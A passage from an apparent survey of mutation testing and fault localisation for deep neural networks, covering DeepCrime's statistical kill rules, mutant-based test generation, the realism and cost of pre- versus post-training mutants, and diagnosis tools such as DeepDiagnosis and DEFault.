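2. If the test set kills the mutant k times, the tester describes the unknown kill probability with a beta distribution, Beta(1 + k, 101 − k). This is the Bayesian result if every probability was equally plausible beforehand. For k = 45 it has an average of 46/102, or 0.45.
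3. The 100 draws come from the same limited pool of trainings, so they exaggerate how much the tester knows. The tester therefore resamples the pool 100 times, repeats the first two steps for each new pool and averages the distributions.
4. The tester measures how far the averaged distribution lies from two ideal ones, in which the test set kills the mutant never or always. The measure is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

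The ratio R is the distance from "never" divided by the distance from "always". An R above 1 is evidence that the test set kills the mutant, and an R below 1 is evidence against it. The revised mutation score is the share of mutants whose R exceeds a limit the tester chooses.

R was 1.00 for both the mutant with 9.29% of the data deleted and the one with 12.38% deleted, which is no evidence either way. DeepCrime's rule killed all five MNIST mutants with a changed activation function, but only two of them, those with sigmoid and softmax functions, had an R clearly above 1.

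A tester would learn more from the kill probability and its margin of error than from R, which is computed from that probability. A narrow distribution around 0.45 hardly overlaps with either ideal, so its distances from both are close to 1, and so is R, their ratio. The same is largely true around 0.8. The mutant with 18.57% of the data deleted had an average kill probability of 0.8 but an R of only 1.05, which Tambon and colleagues class as weak evidence.

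### The killing probability of one input

The statistical rules judge a whole test set. A tester who wants to know which inputs do the work needs a measure for single inputs, and DeepCrime provides one. The tester pairs each training of the original with a training of the mutant. An input exposes the mutant in a pair if the original classifies it correctly and the mutant does not. With n pairs, the killing probability is

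KP(x) = (pairs in which x exposes the mutant) / n

If an input exposes the mutant in two of three pairs, its estimated killing probability is 0.67, but three pairs are too few for a precise estimate. DeepCrime's creators use 90% confidence intervals for these estimates, and their formula gives an interval of 0.25 to 0.92 here.

Even an unchanged program has killing probabilities above zero. If 80% of the networks it trains classify an image correctly, then in a random pair the first network is right and the second wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A killing probability of 0.16 for that image is therefore no evidence of a fault. Killing probabilities are most useful for comparing mutants or inputs.

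DeepCrime calls a mutant trivial if its average killing probability over the training inputs is at least 0.9, because almost any test would reveal it. It also looks for redundant mutants. Mutant B is redundant if the inputs that expose mutant A also expose B, and with higher probability, because a tester who has killed A learns little from killing B. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues, 2026) combines both ideas in a measure of resistance, which is highest for mutants that few inputs expose and whose exposing inputs seldom expose other mutants.

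### Does the score fall when the test set gets worse?

A mutation score is useful only if it distinguishes good test sets from bad ones. The DeepCrime paper tests this on five systems by comparing the score of the full test set with that of a deliberately weakened one. For classifiers, the weakened set leaves out inputs on which the network had low confidence. The paper then repeats the comparison with DeepMutation++. Ahmed and colleagues explain that the sensitivity of a score is its relative change, so a drop from 0.8 to 0.4 is a sensitivity of 50%.

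DeepCrime distinguished the weak sets from the strong ones very well and was significantly more sensitive than DeepMutation++. Its creators attribute this to basing its operators on real faults and to planting the faults before training, so that they can affect everything the network learns. The two tools differ in both respects, so the comparison cannot separate these explanations. The results for MuFF suggest that planting faults before training is not essential. Ahmed and colleagues report that MuFF's post-training mutants were only slightly less sensitive than DeepCrime's and were more stable.

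Earlier, Jahangirova and Tonella had compared mutation scores with neuron coverage and surprise coverage, also using test sets without low-confidence inputs. The mutation score distinguished weak test sets from strong ones better than either coverage measure, though surprise coverage correlated well with the mutation score.

These experiments cover only one kind of weakness, a lack of low-confidence inputs. Such inputs lie close to the point where the network's answer changes, so a small disturbance of any kind is likely to change that answer. Removing them should therefore lower any score based on changed answers. A test set could also be weak because it contains no pictures taken at night, and the experiments do not show whether a mutation score would reveal that. The training data may well have the same gap, in which case DeepCrime's reference would not reveal it.

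### Adding tests that kill the survivors

When a mutant of an ordinary program survives, the developer can usually see which test is missing, such as age 18 in the age check. The developer can't see this from a surviving mutant of a neural network, so *DEEPMETIS* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) searches automatically for inputs that kill the mutant.

They tested the method on an MNIST digit classifier and on a network that estimates where a person is looking from an artificial image of an eye. The search changes a description of the image instead of its pixels, so that the results stay realistic. For a digit, it moves points on the curves that form its outline, and for an eye, it changes properties such as the lighting or the size of the pupil.

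For digits, the search runs each new image through five separately trained copies of the mutant and adds up their scores. A copy scores −1 if it misclassifies the image. Otherwise, its score is the softmax output for the right class minus the highest output for any other class. The search looks for images with the lowest possible total and favours those that differ from images already found. It saves an image only if the original network classifies it correctly and at least one copy of the mutant does not.

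The ordinary test sets already had mutation scores of 100% for digits and 92.5% for eyes by DeepCrime's standard, so Riccio and colleagues weakened them to leave room for improvement. They kept only the 4,813 digits that the network classified with full confidence, less than half of the set, and 4,000 eye images. They then selected 12 digit mutants and 10 eye mutants that the weakened sets did not fully kill. The search added an average of 19 digits or 517 eye images per mutant and raised the average score on these mutants from 2% to 89% for digits and from 29% to 68% for eyes.

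Just 19 digits can make such a difference to a test set of nearly 5,000 because, again, the accuracy of this network hardly varies between trainings. If the original classifies all 19 correctly and the mutant misclassifies half of them, their accuracies differ by about 0.2 percentage points, about three times the standard deviation between trainings on the full test set.

Part of the gain would have been possible without mutants. DLFuzz, a tool that alters pixels to cause wrong answers and activate more neurons, raised the average score for digits to 85%, but it added 91 images per mutant. The difference between DLFuzz and the mutant-based tool was statistically significant for only two of the 12 mutants. For digits, the main benefit of searching with mutants was having fewer images to label. A third tool, DeepJanus, reached 61% for digits and 33% for eyes, but it also added far fewer images.

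Riccio and colleagues then tested whether the new inputs would reveal faults that the search had not targeted. They left out one mutant at a time, added the inputs generated for mutants from other operators to the test set, and checked whether the enlarged set killed the mutant left out. It did in 117 of 130 runs for digits and 71 of 100 for eyes, or 82% overall.

The result for digits is impressive because the search had added only about 110 images. For eyes it had added around 4,600, more than doubling the test set. Some of the improvement there could come from the larger number of images, and a comparison with 4,600 ordinary eye images would have shown how much. A team with a normal MNIST test set would have had no surviving mutants to work on, so the method seems most useful where good test data are scarce.

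### Ranking inputs by how often mutants disagree

All the definitions of killing so far need labels, because they depend on accuracy or on whether the original was right. Mutants can also help testers decide which inputs to label. The tester runs an unlabelled input through the original and a set of mutants, and counts the mutants that disagree with the original. If seven of ten mutants disagree on one photograph and only one of ten on another, the original's answer for the first photograph is less stable and more likely to be wrong.

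Ahmed and colleagues list this ranking of inputs among the uses of mutation in deep learning. The best-known method is PRIMA, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021. It changes both the inputs and the network, and uses a model trained on labelled examples to combine the results into one ranking.

The idea is closely related to Monte Carlo dropout, where each run is in effect a mutant with some neurons blocked. Like other uncertainty scores, it probably misses errors that the network learned from wrong labels, because small changes to the weights will seldom alter those answers.

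### Mutants for uncertain robots

*UAMTERS* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the connection with dropout to test robots. Its mutants keep dropout on while the robot is working. One operator switches off single neurons, with a probability between 10% and 50%. The other switches off square blocks of neighbouring neurons, which suits networks that process images. The combinations give 54 mutants per network.

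The study covers three robots: one that removes stickers from laptops, one that finds the screws for taking laptops apart, and one that detects faces. They use eight networks between them. All eight are object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and name it. The output for one image is a list of objects, so the question of what counts as a different output arises again. Lu and colleagues compare the two lists object by object:

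- A match is an object that both networks find, with the same name and boxes that overlap by more than half (the shared area divided by the total area).
- A miss is an object that only the original finds.
- A ghost is an object that only the mutant finds.

They first tried a traditional score, under which a test set kills a mutant if, on at least one image, misses or ghosts appear significantly more often over repeated runs than chance would explain. On the face detectors, this score was 1.000 for all three test sets, so it could not distinguish them. Ma and colleagues had foreseen this problem in 2018 and avoided rules that a single input can satisfy.

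The new scores measure the share of objects on which the mutant and the original differ. If the original finds ten objects, and the mutant misses two of them and adds one that the original did not find, the miss score is 2/10 = 0.20 and the combined score is 3/11 = 0.27. On one face detector, the miss score was 0.50 for images with few faces, 0.32 for images with more and 0.19 for crowds.

Other scores measure how much the mutation changes the network's uncertainty. If the original always names an object "sticker" and the mutant gives a different name in three runs out of ten, the variation ratio rises from 0 to 0.3, and the score is 0.3. Lu and colleagues combine five measures of uncertainty with matches, misses and ghosts, which gives 15 scores. Some of these scores are redundant. For misses, four of the five measures have the same value, to three decimal places, on every network and test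 set. Two of the four concern the object's name and two the position of its box, so they should not agree so exactly. The program probably assigns a fixed value when an object has disappeared.

The new scores separated the test sets much better than the traditional score did. Most of the new scores also rose with the amount of dropout, as one would expect, since switching off more neurons should change more outputs. The better separation is more useful, but it does not establish which test set is better at finding failures. The new scores measure how much the outputs change on average instead of counting killed mutants, which makes them closer to DeepMutation's average error rate. A high score shows that a test set contains objects whose detection is easily disturbed. Lu and colleagues conclude that images with few faces are better at revealing failures caused by uncertainty, but to confirm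 this they would need to compare the scores with failures of the robots in use.

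## How well mutants stand in for real faults, and what they cost

A test set that kills every mutant gives developers little assurance if the mutants behave nothing like the faults developers make. In 2021 Panichella and Liem doubted that mutants of neural networks behave like real faults, and even that some of the methods for making them count as mutation testing. In studies since then, the mutants that most closely resemble real faults have mostly been pre-training mutants, which take far longer to make than post-training ones.

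### The critique of 2021

The argument starts with a comparison between training a network and test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests first and then revise the program until it passes them. The training algorithm acts as the programmer, revising the weights until the network gets enough of the answers right. The trained network is the program, and the training data, which list inputs with their right answers, are its tests. The held-out test set is a second test suite, which developers use to decide whether to accept the finished network.

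Mutation testing changes the program but not the tests. An operator that relabels 10% of the cats as dogs changes the training data, which here would amount to changing the tests. Panichella and Liem argue that such an operator shows whether good training data produce a better network than bad data, and that we learn nothing about the tests from it. It is unclear whether operators that change the training script change the program, because the script could be either the program or the specification from which the algorithm produces it. Only operators applied after training clearly change the program.

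However, post-training operators fit badly with the competent programmer hypothesis. In ordinary mutation testing, the tester imitates a small mistake by a person whose program is nearly correct. Here a training algorithm takes the programmer's place. It adjusts weights by a fixed procedure and never duplicates a layer, so some of these operators create faults that training cannot produce. "Nearly correct" is also hard to define for a network. An ordinary program should pass all its tests, but a network that gets every training example right has probably overfitted, and even a perfect score on the test set would not guarantee that it behaves as people intended.

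The coupling effect depends on a distinction between simple and complex faults, but Panichella and Liem see no clear one for neural networks. Retraining a program may change every weight even when the program has not been mutated. Altering one neuron may have a large effect or none, depending on the neuron. Some of the most harmful real mistakes are also not small, such as collecting a biased dataset in which no single example can be identified as wrong.

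They also point out that machine learning teams normally use one test set for every network that performs a given task, but a mutation score applies to a test set paired with a particular program. The same test set could therefore be adequate for one network but not for its successor.

### Replies to the critique

The objection about training data depends on which tests the score judges. DeepCrime, the main pre-training tool, scores the held-out test set, and relabelling the cats in the training data does not change that set. One can treat the training data and training script together as source code that the algorithm compiles into a network, so relabelling changes the source code. Panichella and Liem's advice to state explicitly what counts as the program and what counts as the test is still sound, because the same images can be used as either.

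The competent programmer hypothesis is a weaker basis for an objection, because it is in doubt for ordinary programs too. *TensorMutation* cites an earlier result by the same team that even chains of several standard mutations fail to reproduce most real faults in conventional code. Mutants are still useful there. Ahmed and colleagues describe studies of Java projects and Google's production systems in which tests that killed mutants also tended to detect real bugs. A mutant therefore doesn't have to resemble a human mistake, as long as the same tests detect both.

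Researchers can check whether this is true of neural networks. Panichella and Liem called for research into what makes a mutant realistic, and the most direct answer so far is a December 2025 study by Ahmed and colleagues.

### Coupling strength and overlap

The study starts from the killing probability of each test input, the share of paired trainings in which the input exposes the mutant. It computes the same number for a real fault by comparing the faulty program with its repaired version. The repaired version also serves as the original from which the tools make mutants. If M(t) is the killing probability of input t for the mutant and F(t) is its killing probability for the real fault, then

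coupling strength = Σ min(M(t), F(t)) / Σ M(t)

overlap = Σ min(M(t), F(t)) / Σ max(M(t), F(t))

Suppose the test set has three inputs:

| Input | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |

Coupling strength is 1/1.5, or 0.67, and overlap is 1/2.5, or 0.4. Coupling is high when the inputs that expose the mutant also expose the real fault. High overlap also requires that the inputs that expose the real fault expose the mutant. The third input always exposes the fault and never the mutant, so it lowers overlap but doesn't affect coupling.

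Both measures depend on how much damage the mutant does. Coupling favours mild mutants. A mutant with a killing probability of 0.1 on all three inputs has a coupling strength of 0.3/0.3 = 1, but its overlap with the fault is only 0.3/2 = 0.15. Overlap favours mutants that are about as damaging as the fault, because it cannot exceed the smaller of the two sums divided by the larger. In the table this limit is 1.5/2 = 0.75. A mutant that does a tenth as much damage as the fault cannot have an overlap above 0.1, even if every input that exposes the mutant also exposes the fault.

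### Results on 86 real faults

Ahmed and colleagues used 86 faults from four public collections. Nineteen were in training data, such as missing values, wrong labels and duplicates, and 67 were in training programs. The researchers trained every version five times. They generated the pre-training mutants with DeepCrime, with a median of 153 per fault. They generated the post-training mutants with DeepMutation++, both by running it five times on each trained network with default settings and by changing a growing share of the neurons or weights, from 1% to 100%.

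For each fault they took the median score of each group of mutants and noted which group had the highest:

| | Highest median coupling | Highest median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training mutants | 56 faults | 64 faults |
| Post-training, default settings | 9 faults | 1 fault |
| Post-training, growing share | 21 faults | 21 faults |

These counts somewhat overstate the advantage of pre-training mutants, because Ahmed and colleagues counted ties as wins for pre-training, on the grounds that it more often produced a few extremely realistic mutants. They do not give the number of ties, but for seven faults both measures were close to zero for most mutants of every kind. If all seven were ties, the totals without them would be 49 and 57, still more than half of the 86 faults. A significance test on the medians, which does not depend on the rule for ties, also favoured pre-training mutants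 on both measures (p < 0.001).

The lead of pre-training mutants varied across the four collections. In one, they had the highest median coupling for only eight of 18 faults. All mutants resembled faults in training data less than they resembled faults in programs. This is partly a problem with the benchmark, because the collection of data faults contains no definitive repaired versions. The team cleaned each dataset in several ways and treated the version that gave the best network as the repair.

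The differences between individual operators were also modest. Most pre-training operators had a median coupling above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for the best post-training operator, which blocks neurons. Median overlap ranged from about 0.15 to 0.25 for pre-training operators and stayed below 0.2 for post-training ones. The paper concludes that the advantage in overlap holds for every pre-training operator, but inverting neurons after training gave a median overlap of 0.17 to 0.18, slightly more than changing the initial weights before training.

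An overlap of 0.2 means that a mutant and a fault that are equally easy to detect share only a third of their total killing probability. Some mutants had overlaps close to 1, but a tester can recognise these only by comparing them with the real fault, which a team using mutants does not have.

High coupling is limited evidence that mutants stand in well for real faults. One of the three best operators on this measure removes the validation set, which some programs use during training to decide when to stop. *TensorMutation* reports that this operator left the trained weights unchanged in 13 of the 17 programs to which it applied. Its high coupling therefore probably comes from very mild mutants, exposed by a few borderline inputs that almost any disturbance would affect.

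Severity may also explain part of the gap between the two kinds of mutant. DeepMutation++ discards mutants that fall below 90% of the original's accuracy. If the original is right on 90% of inputs, its mutants must be right on at least 81%. A real fault that lowers accuracy to 45% reduces it five times as much as the worst mutant the tool can keep, so their overlap can hardly exceed 0.2. A tool with a looser limit might produce more realistic post-training mutants without new operators.

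### Mutants as substitutes in experiments

Besides judging test sets with mutants, researchers use them to evaluate tools that repair networks, locate faults or clean training data, usually because real faults are hard to reproduce. The results on the 86 faults suggest that such evaluations can mislead. For example, a repair tool that searches for faulty weights should do well on mutants made by changing a few weights, but it may do badly if the developer chose the wrong loss function, since that mistake affects every weight.

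Pre-training mutants are the better choice here, and their operators match common mistakes. Of the 67 program faults, 54 include at least one type of mistake that a set of 11 DeepCrime operators imitates. But two networks may fail on the same inputs for different reasons, and Ahmed and Makedonski acknowledge that a high overlap does not establish a common cause. This matters for studies of fault localisation, which need to identify the cause.

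Studies that use mutants can still reach correct conclusions despite the low overlap between mutants and real faults. For example, a repair tool that beats another on mutants may well beat it on real faults too, even if no mutant closely resembles a real fault. Researchers can test this by repeating the comparison on the few real faults available and checking whether the tools rank in the same order.

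### The cost of retraining

Pre-training mutants take a lot of computing time because the tester has to train each one from scratch, and the statistical killing rule requires doing this many times per mutant. If one training takes a minute, training 200 mutants 20 times each takes 67 hours. For some of the networks in the study of 86 faults, the mutants alone took days of computing.

*TEASMA* contains the most widely cited comparison of running times. On LeNet-5 with MNIST digits, mutation analysis took over 123 hours with DeepCrime and less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++, making DeepCrime more than 150 times slower. Later papers quote the 123 hours and the factor of 150 separately, but both come from this one experiment, on a network that is tiny by current standards. Ahmed and colleagues report that MuFF generates its post-training mutants about 61 times faster than DeepCrime. That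 ratio covers only making the mutants, while the factor of 150 also includes running the tests on them, so comparing the ratios does not show which of the two post-training tools, MuFF or DeepMutation++, is faster.

Post-training mutants can also take a long time to run. Ahmed and Makedonski describe an experiment with DeepMutation, which makes both pre-training and post-training mutants. The experiment ran each of nearly 5,000 mutants of three networks on 10,000 test inputs. These 50 million runs took about three weeks on a powerful server.

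### Making fewer mutants

One remedy is to make only the mutants that are worth having. Ahmed and Makedonski score each mutant on realism, which is the overlap defined above, and on resistance, which depends on how rarely and how selectively the test inputs expose the mutant. Let S be the mutant's average killing probability over the test set, and let C(t) be the average killing probability of input t over all mutants. Then

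resistance = (1 − S) × (1 − Σ M(t)C(t) / Σ M(t))

Suppose there are only two mutants, with killing probabilities of (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0) on three inputs. The averages C are 1, 0.25 and 0. The first mutant has S = 0.5, and the fraction is (1 + 0.125)/1.5 = 0.75, so its resistance is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The second mutant's resistance is 0, because the only input that exposes it also exposes the other mutant every time.

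The researchers grouped similar settings of each operator, such as deleting between 5% and 15% of the training data. They kept a group if at least a quarter of its mutants were above the median for both resistance and realism. They chose the groups using 62 of the real faults and tested the choice on the other 24. For those 24, the number of mutants fell by 55.6%, from 4,939 to 2,194, while median resistance and realism hardly changed.

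Deleting 55.6% of the mutants at random would also have left the medians roughly the same. A better measure of the selection's benefit is the share of mutants above the median on both scores, which rose from 22.1% to 26.6%. The number of these good mutants fell from about 1,090 to 580, so the method discarded 47% of them and 58% of the others, which is only slightly better than chance. If the same reduction applied to the MNIST experiment, DeepCrime would still need about 55 hours.

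### Running mutants faster without changing the score

A second remedy speeds up the tests. Most post-training mutants share their first layers with the original network, so they repeat calculations the original has already done. In *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization*, Ghanbari, Greenman and colleagues (2026) store the results of the shared layers and run only the rest of each mutant. Their tool, Mure, groups mutants by the stored results they need. For networks with shortcuts between distant layers, it first identifies which earlier layers the changed part still depends on.

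Suppose a network has ten layers that take equally long to run, and 100 mutants all have their first change in layer 8. Running every layer of every mutant takes 1,000 layer calculations per input. If the tester stores the output of layer 7 and reuses it, the first seven layers run once and the last three run 100 times, for a total of 307 layer calculations.

The saving is smaller in practice because many mutants change early layers. On 15 networks, Mure reduced computation by 44.54% on average. The saving shrinks as a mutant changes more neurons, but it was still over 20% when 5% of the neurons changed. Two earlier methods saved more, 63.59% and 88.97% on average, but introduced errors into the mutation score. Ghanbari and colleagues prove that Mure gives the same outcome as running every mutant in full.

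This helps little with pre-training mutants, because retraining usually changes the weights in every layer and leaves no shared results to store. It also does not shorten the training.

### Predicting what retraining would do

*TensorMutation* (November 2026) attempts to get pre-training mutants without the retraining. A second network learns how a fault such as a lower learning rate changes the weights, then predicts the changes for a network it has never seen. The researchers built it in three steps:

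1. They trained 71 small classifiers and made pre-training mutants of them with 11 of DeepCrime's operators, which gave 25,252 pairs of an original and a mutant. Both members of a pair started from the same random seed, so that the difference between their weights came from the planted fault.
2. They represented each original as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as the connections between them. The second network received the graph and the requested fault, and learned to predict the change in every weight. Training rewarded it for matching both the mutant's answers and the direction of the changes in its weights.
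3. To make a new mutant, they add the predicted changes to the weights of a trained network.

The predictions are rough. On nine classifiers kept out of training, the new mutants had a median overlap of 0.232 with the DeepCrime mutants they were meant to imitate. The predicted changes pointed somewhat in the right direction, but their median error was 1.03, slightly worse than the error of 1 from predicting no change.

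The comparison with real faults gave better results. The researchers included a control with random changes of the same size as the predicted ones. Median overlap with 12 real faults was:

| Mutants | Median overlap |
|---|---|
| *TensorMutation* | 0.181 |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 |
| Random changes of the same size | 0.117 |
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 |

Only the difference between *TensorMutation* and DeepMutation++ was statistically significant. Every method scored zero on two of the 12 faults, so those faults could not distinguish the methods. One had only seven test inputs, and the other had 200 but only two different ones.

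These results don't show that the imitation is more realistic than DeepCrime. On most of the held-out classifiers, its mutants did more damage than the DeepCrime mutants they imitated, which raises their overlap with a real fault when that fault is severe. DeepCrime's overlap with one fault was only 0.008, but its mutants were so mild that they could not have scored higher. Leaving out the faults on which everything scored zero, DeepCrime did better than the imitation on the two faults that caused the fewest failures.

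In the study's control, random changes to the weights resembled real faults nearly as much as mutants derived from a catalogue of real mistakes did, and twice as much as mutants from the established post-training tool. With 12 faults this could be partly luck, but it suggests that much of the measured realism comes from doing the right amount of damage, and that a network's borderline inputs fail first whatever the cause. The study of 86 faults had no such control, so its scores may reflect the networks' general fragility as well as resemblance to particular faults.

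### Predicting fault detection with unrealistic mutants

*TEASMA* avoids the question of realism. Its researchers accept that post-training mutants may not resemble human mistakes and ask only whether the mutation score predicts how many faults a test set will detect. If it does, a team can assess an unlabelled test set first and pay for labels only if the set is good enough. The method needs the network's labelled training data:

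1. The tester groups the misclassified training inputs into clusters of similar failures and treats each cluster as a fault.
2. The tester draws many subsets of different sizes from the training data. For each one, the tester computes the mutation score and the fault detection rate, which is the share of clusters with at least one input in the subset.
3. The tester fits a curve that gives the detection rate for any mutation score.
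4. For a new test set, the tester computes the mutation score, reads the predicted detection rate from the curve and calculates a margin of error. This needs no labels, because the mutants' answers can be compared with the original network's.

The curve is necessary because the same mutation score can correspond to different detection rates on different networks. A score of 0.8 corresponded to a detection rate of about 0.2 on one network and 0.8 on another. The score's correlation with the detection rate also depends on how the score is computed. The correlation was at least 0.98 for DeepMutation's count of killed classes, but below 0.1 for the average share of mutants that each input exposes.

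The researchers tested the method on eight combinations of network and image collection, using random subsets of the test data. The typical error in the predicted detection rate was 0.09 with the mutation score. With surprise coverage based on DSA, the paper reports 0.17, although its eight individual figures average 0.16. The mutation score was more accurate on six combinations, and DSA-based surprise coverage was slightly more accurate on the other two. Surprise coverage based on LSA was much worse, and on two networks the true detection rates were about eight times the predicted ones. The method needed about five times as much computing time with mutants as with DSA.

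An error of 0.09 is small enough to be useful, but the "faults" are clusters of similar-looking failures. The method assigns each failure in the test data to the nearest cluster from the training data, so it would count a new kind of failure as an old one. It also assumes that the test inputs resemble the training inputs.

A more basic doubt is that larger subsets both kill more mutants and contain failures from more clusters, so the two numbers would rise together even if mutants had nothing to do with faults. Suppose a cluster accounts for five of 10,000 test images. The probability that a random subset contains at least one of the five is about 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41 for a subset of 1,000 images and about 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97 for a subset of 5,000. A tester could therefore predict the detection rate of a random subset fairly well from its size alone, a simple baseline that the study did not include.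 Size would predict detection much less well for test sets that a team had selected by uncertainty or variety. Comparing such sets at equal size would show how much the mutants add to the prediction.

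## Tracing wrong outputs to data, training code or weights

Unlike a tester who has planted a mutant, a developer who meets a real failure doesn't know its cause and has to work backwards from the wrong output. In the age check, the failure can be traced to a single line of code, but a network that classifies a lorry as a ship has no such line. Most of its weights contribute to most of its answers, and there is no list of correct weights to compare them with.

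The mistake may also have occurred many training steps earlier. Training on 60,000 images in batches of 100, with ten passes through the data, takes 6,000 steps, and each step can change every weight. Wrong labels in an early batch therefore affect all the later steps. It is also hard to tell the kind of mistake from the wrong output, because bad labels, an unsuitable learning rate and a missing layer can all make a network confuse lorries with ships.

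### Watching training for symptoms

One way to narrow the search is to look for trouble while the network is still training. Wardat, Le and Rajan (2021), in *DeepLocalize*, built a tool that makes the following checks after every batch:

1. As the batch passes through the network, the tool computes the average output of each layer, before and after the activation function.
2. It computes the loss and the accuracy, and checks whether they are still improving.
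3. It goes back through the layers and checks the weights and the latest changes to them.
4. It stops at the first abnormal value and reports the layer and the stage of the calculation. A value is abnormal if it is infinite or undefined, if an average is zero too often, or if an average has not changed for 50 batches.

On 40 faulty programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub, the tool detected a problem in 34 and located it correctly in 21. The checks built into Keras, a deep learning library, detected 32 but located none. The layer the tool names may not be the source of the fault. In one program the learning rate, which applies to the whole network, was 0.1 instead of 0.001, but the tool reported an error in the second layer because the numbers first looked wrong there.

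A follow-up tool also suggests repairs. Wardat, Dantas Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *DeepDiagnosis*, defined eight symptoms and collected the possible causes of each from earlier work. Four of them are:

| Symptom | Check | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Dead neurons | More than 70% of a layer's ReLU neurons are inactive | Learning rate too high or too low, large negative bias, bad initial weights |
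| Saturated activation | More than half of the inputs to an S-shaped activation function lie beyond ±5 | Badly scaled data, bad initial weights, learning rate too high or too low |
| Vanishing gradient | The average size of the gradients is below 0.0000001 | Too many layers, learning rate too low, S-shaped activation functions, bad initial weights |
| Stuck loss | The loss is no lower than its average over the previous five steps | Unsuitable data, wrong number of layers, wrong learning rate, wrong activation function |

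The gradient for a weight in an early layer can vanish because it is a product that includes the slope of the activation function in every later layer. The slope of the sigmoid, a common S-shaped activation function, never exceeds 0.25. With 12 such layers, one neuron in each and connecting weights of 1, the product of the slopes is at most 0.25¹², or about 0.00000006. This is below the limit in the table, and the early layers will hardly learn anything.

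Every symptom in the table has several possible causes, so DeepDiagnosis chooses among them with a decision tree. The tree has 24 rules that lead to seven repairs, such as changing the loss function or the learning rate. For dead neurons, the tool first checks whether the data are badly scaled, because that is the most common cause. If the data, the initial weights and the learning rate all look normal, it suggests another activation function. DeepDiagnosis recognised 46 of 53 faulty programs as faulty, located the fault in 34 and suggested the right repair for 28, or about half of the 53.

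Some faults produce no symptoms. In two of the programs that DeepDiagnosis missed, the training data may have overlapped with the validation data, which would have made the accuracy look good. *TTrace* (2025) describes a similar problem in training across many processors, where a faulty program can have nearly the same loss and gradient curves as a correct one. It proposes comparing the values inside the network with those of a reference program, allowing for rounding errors.

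*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a real fault in an image-generation library. To save time, one function merged three layers into one but left the old layers in place. Developers could then fine-tune the old layers without affecting the output. They saw no error message or abnormal values, but the model's behavior did not change. The paper's tool, DEFault++, takes measurements inside each component of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In a study with 21 developers, 57.1% of repairs were correct without the tool and 83.3% were correct with it.

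### Learning to recognise faults from mutants

Hand-written rules become harder to maintain as the list of faults grows, because each new rule has to fit with the old ones. Wardat, Dantas Cruz and colleagues (2023), in *An Effective Data-Driven Approach for Localizing Deep Learning Faults*, trained a network to recognise faults instead. They took 30 good programs from the data science site Kaggle and used DeepCrime to make mutants with one or more faults. They recorded how each mutant trained over 40 passes through its data, including the average weights and gradients in each layer. Their network, Deep4Deep, was trained to identify the planted faults from this record and a description of the layers. With eight kinds of fault to identify, 87% of the faults it reported in new mutants were present (precision), and it found 79% of the faults present (recall).

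Deep4Deep detected a fault in each of 44 real faulty programs, but the benchmark contained no correct programs, so a tool that called every program faulty would have done equally well. Deep4Deep diagnosed 24 of the 44 correctly, compared with 26 for DeepDiagnosis, which uses hand-written rules. Its success rate was lower for individual faults, as it identified 25 of the 65 in these programs.

Jahan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, divided the task into levels. Their tool, DEFault, works as follows:

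1. One classifier uses measurements from training to decide whether the program is faulty.
2. If it is, seven more classifiers each check for one category of fault, such as a wrong loss function or a fault in the layers.
3. For faulty settings, another four classifiers look for the one responsible, such as the learning rate or the batch size. For faulty layers, the tool estimates which features of the network's design contributed most to the verdict.

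The team trained DEFault on mutants of 60 programs from Stack Overflow, 14,652 in all, and tested it on other mutants and on 52 real faulty programs. It compared the tool with DeepLocalize, with UMLAUT and AutoTrainer, which also use hand-written rules, and with DeepFD, an earlier tool that learned from mutants. Their accuracy in naming the category of fault was:

| | Mutants | Real programs |
|---|---|---|
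| DEFault | 92% | 63% |
| DeepFD | 76% | 52% |
| UMLAUT | 52% | 27% |
| AutoTrainer | 35% | 19% |
| DeepLocalize | 21% | 13% |

Every tool did much worse on real programs than on mutants, including the tools with hand-written rules. Those tools were not trained on mutants, so the real programs must be harder to diagnose in some way. DEFault's score on mutants may also be too high. The team seems to have split the mutants randomly into training and test sets. If so, the tool was trained on other mutants of the same programs it was tested on. One of its most influential measurements was graphics memory use, which depends on the network's size and the computer as well as on any fault, and could help the tool recognise a familiar program. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test such tools on programs kept entirely out of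 training.

Even 63% is generous, because a diagnosis counted as correct if it named at least one of a program's fault types. One program from Stack Overflow, meant to judge the severity of car crashes from photographs, had the wrong number of neurons in its last layer, an unsuitable activation function and the wrong loss function. A tool that named only the loss function would have been counted as correct despite missing the other two faults.

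### Scoring suspicious neurons

Sometimes the developer has only the trained network and no record of its training. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, adapted a method from ordinary debugging to this situation. In an ordinary program, a line is suspicious if it runs often in failing tests and seldom in passing ones. DeepFault treats neurons like lines, and counts a neuron as having run if its activation exceeds a threshold. One of its formulas, called Tarantula, is

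suspiciousness = (a_f/F) / (a_f/F + a_p/P)

Here F and P are the total numbers of failing and passing inputs, and a_f and a_p are the numbers of failing and passing inputs that activate the neuron. Suppose 10 inputs fail and 90 pass, and a neuron is active on 8 of the failing inputs and 18 of the passing ones. Then a_f/F is 0.8 and a_p/P is 0.2, so its suspiciousness is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. A neuron that is active on every input scores 0.5, because both fractions are 1.

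The formula can give a high score based on little evidence. A neuron active on one failing input and no passing inputs scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0) = 1, the highest possible value. Another formula in the paper, Ochiai, divides a_f by the square root of F × (a_f + a_p). It gives this neuron 0.32 and the one in the example 0.50, which seems more sensible.

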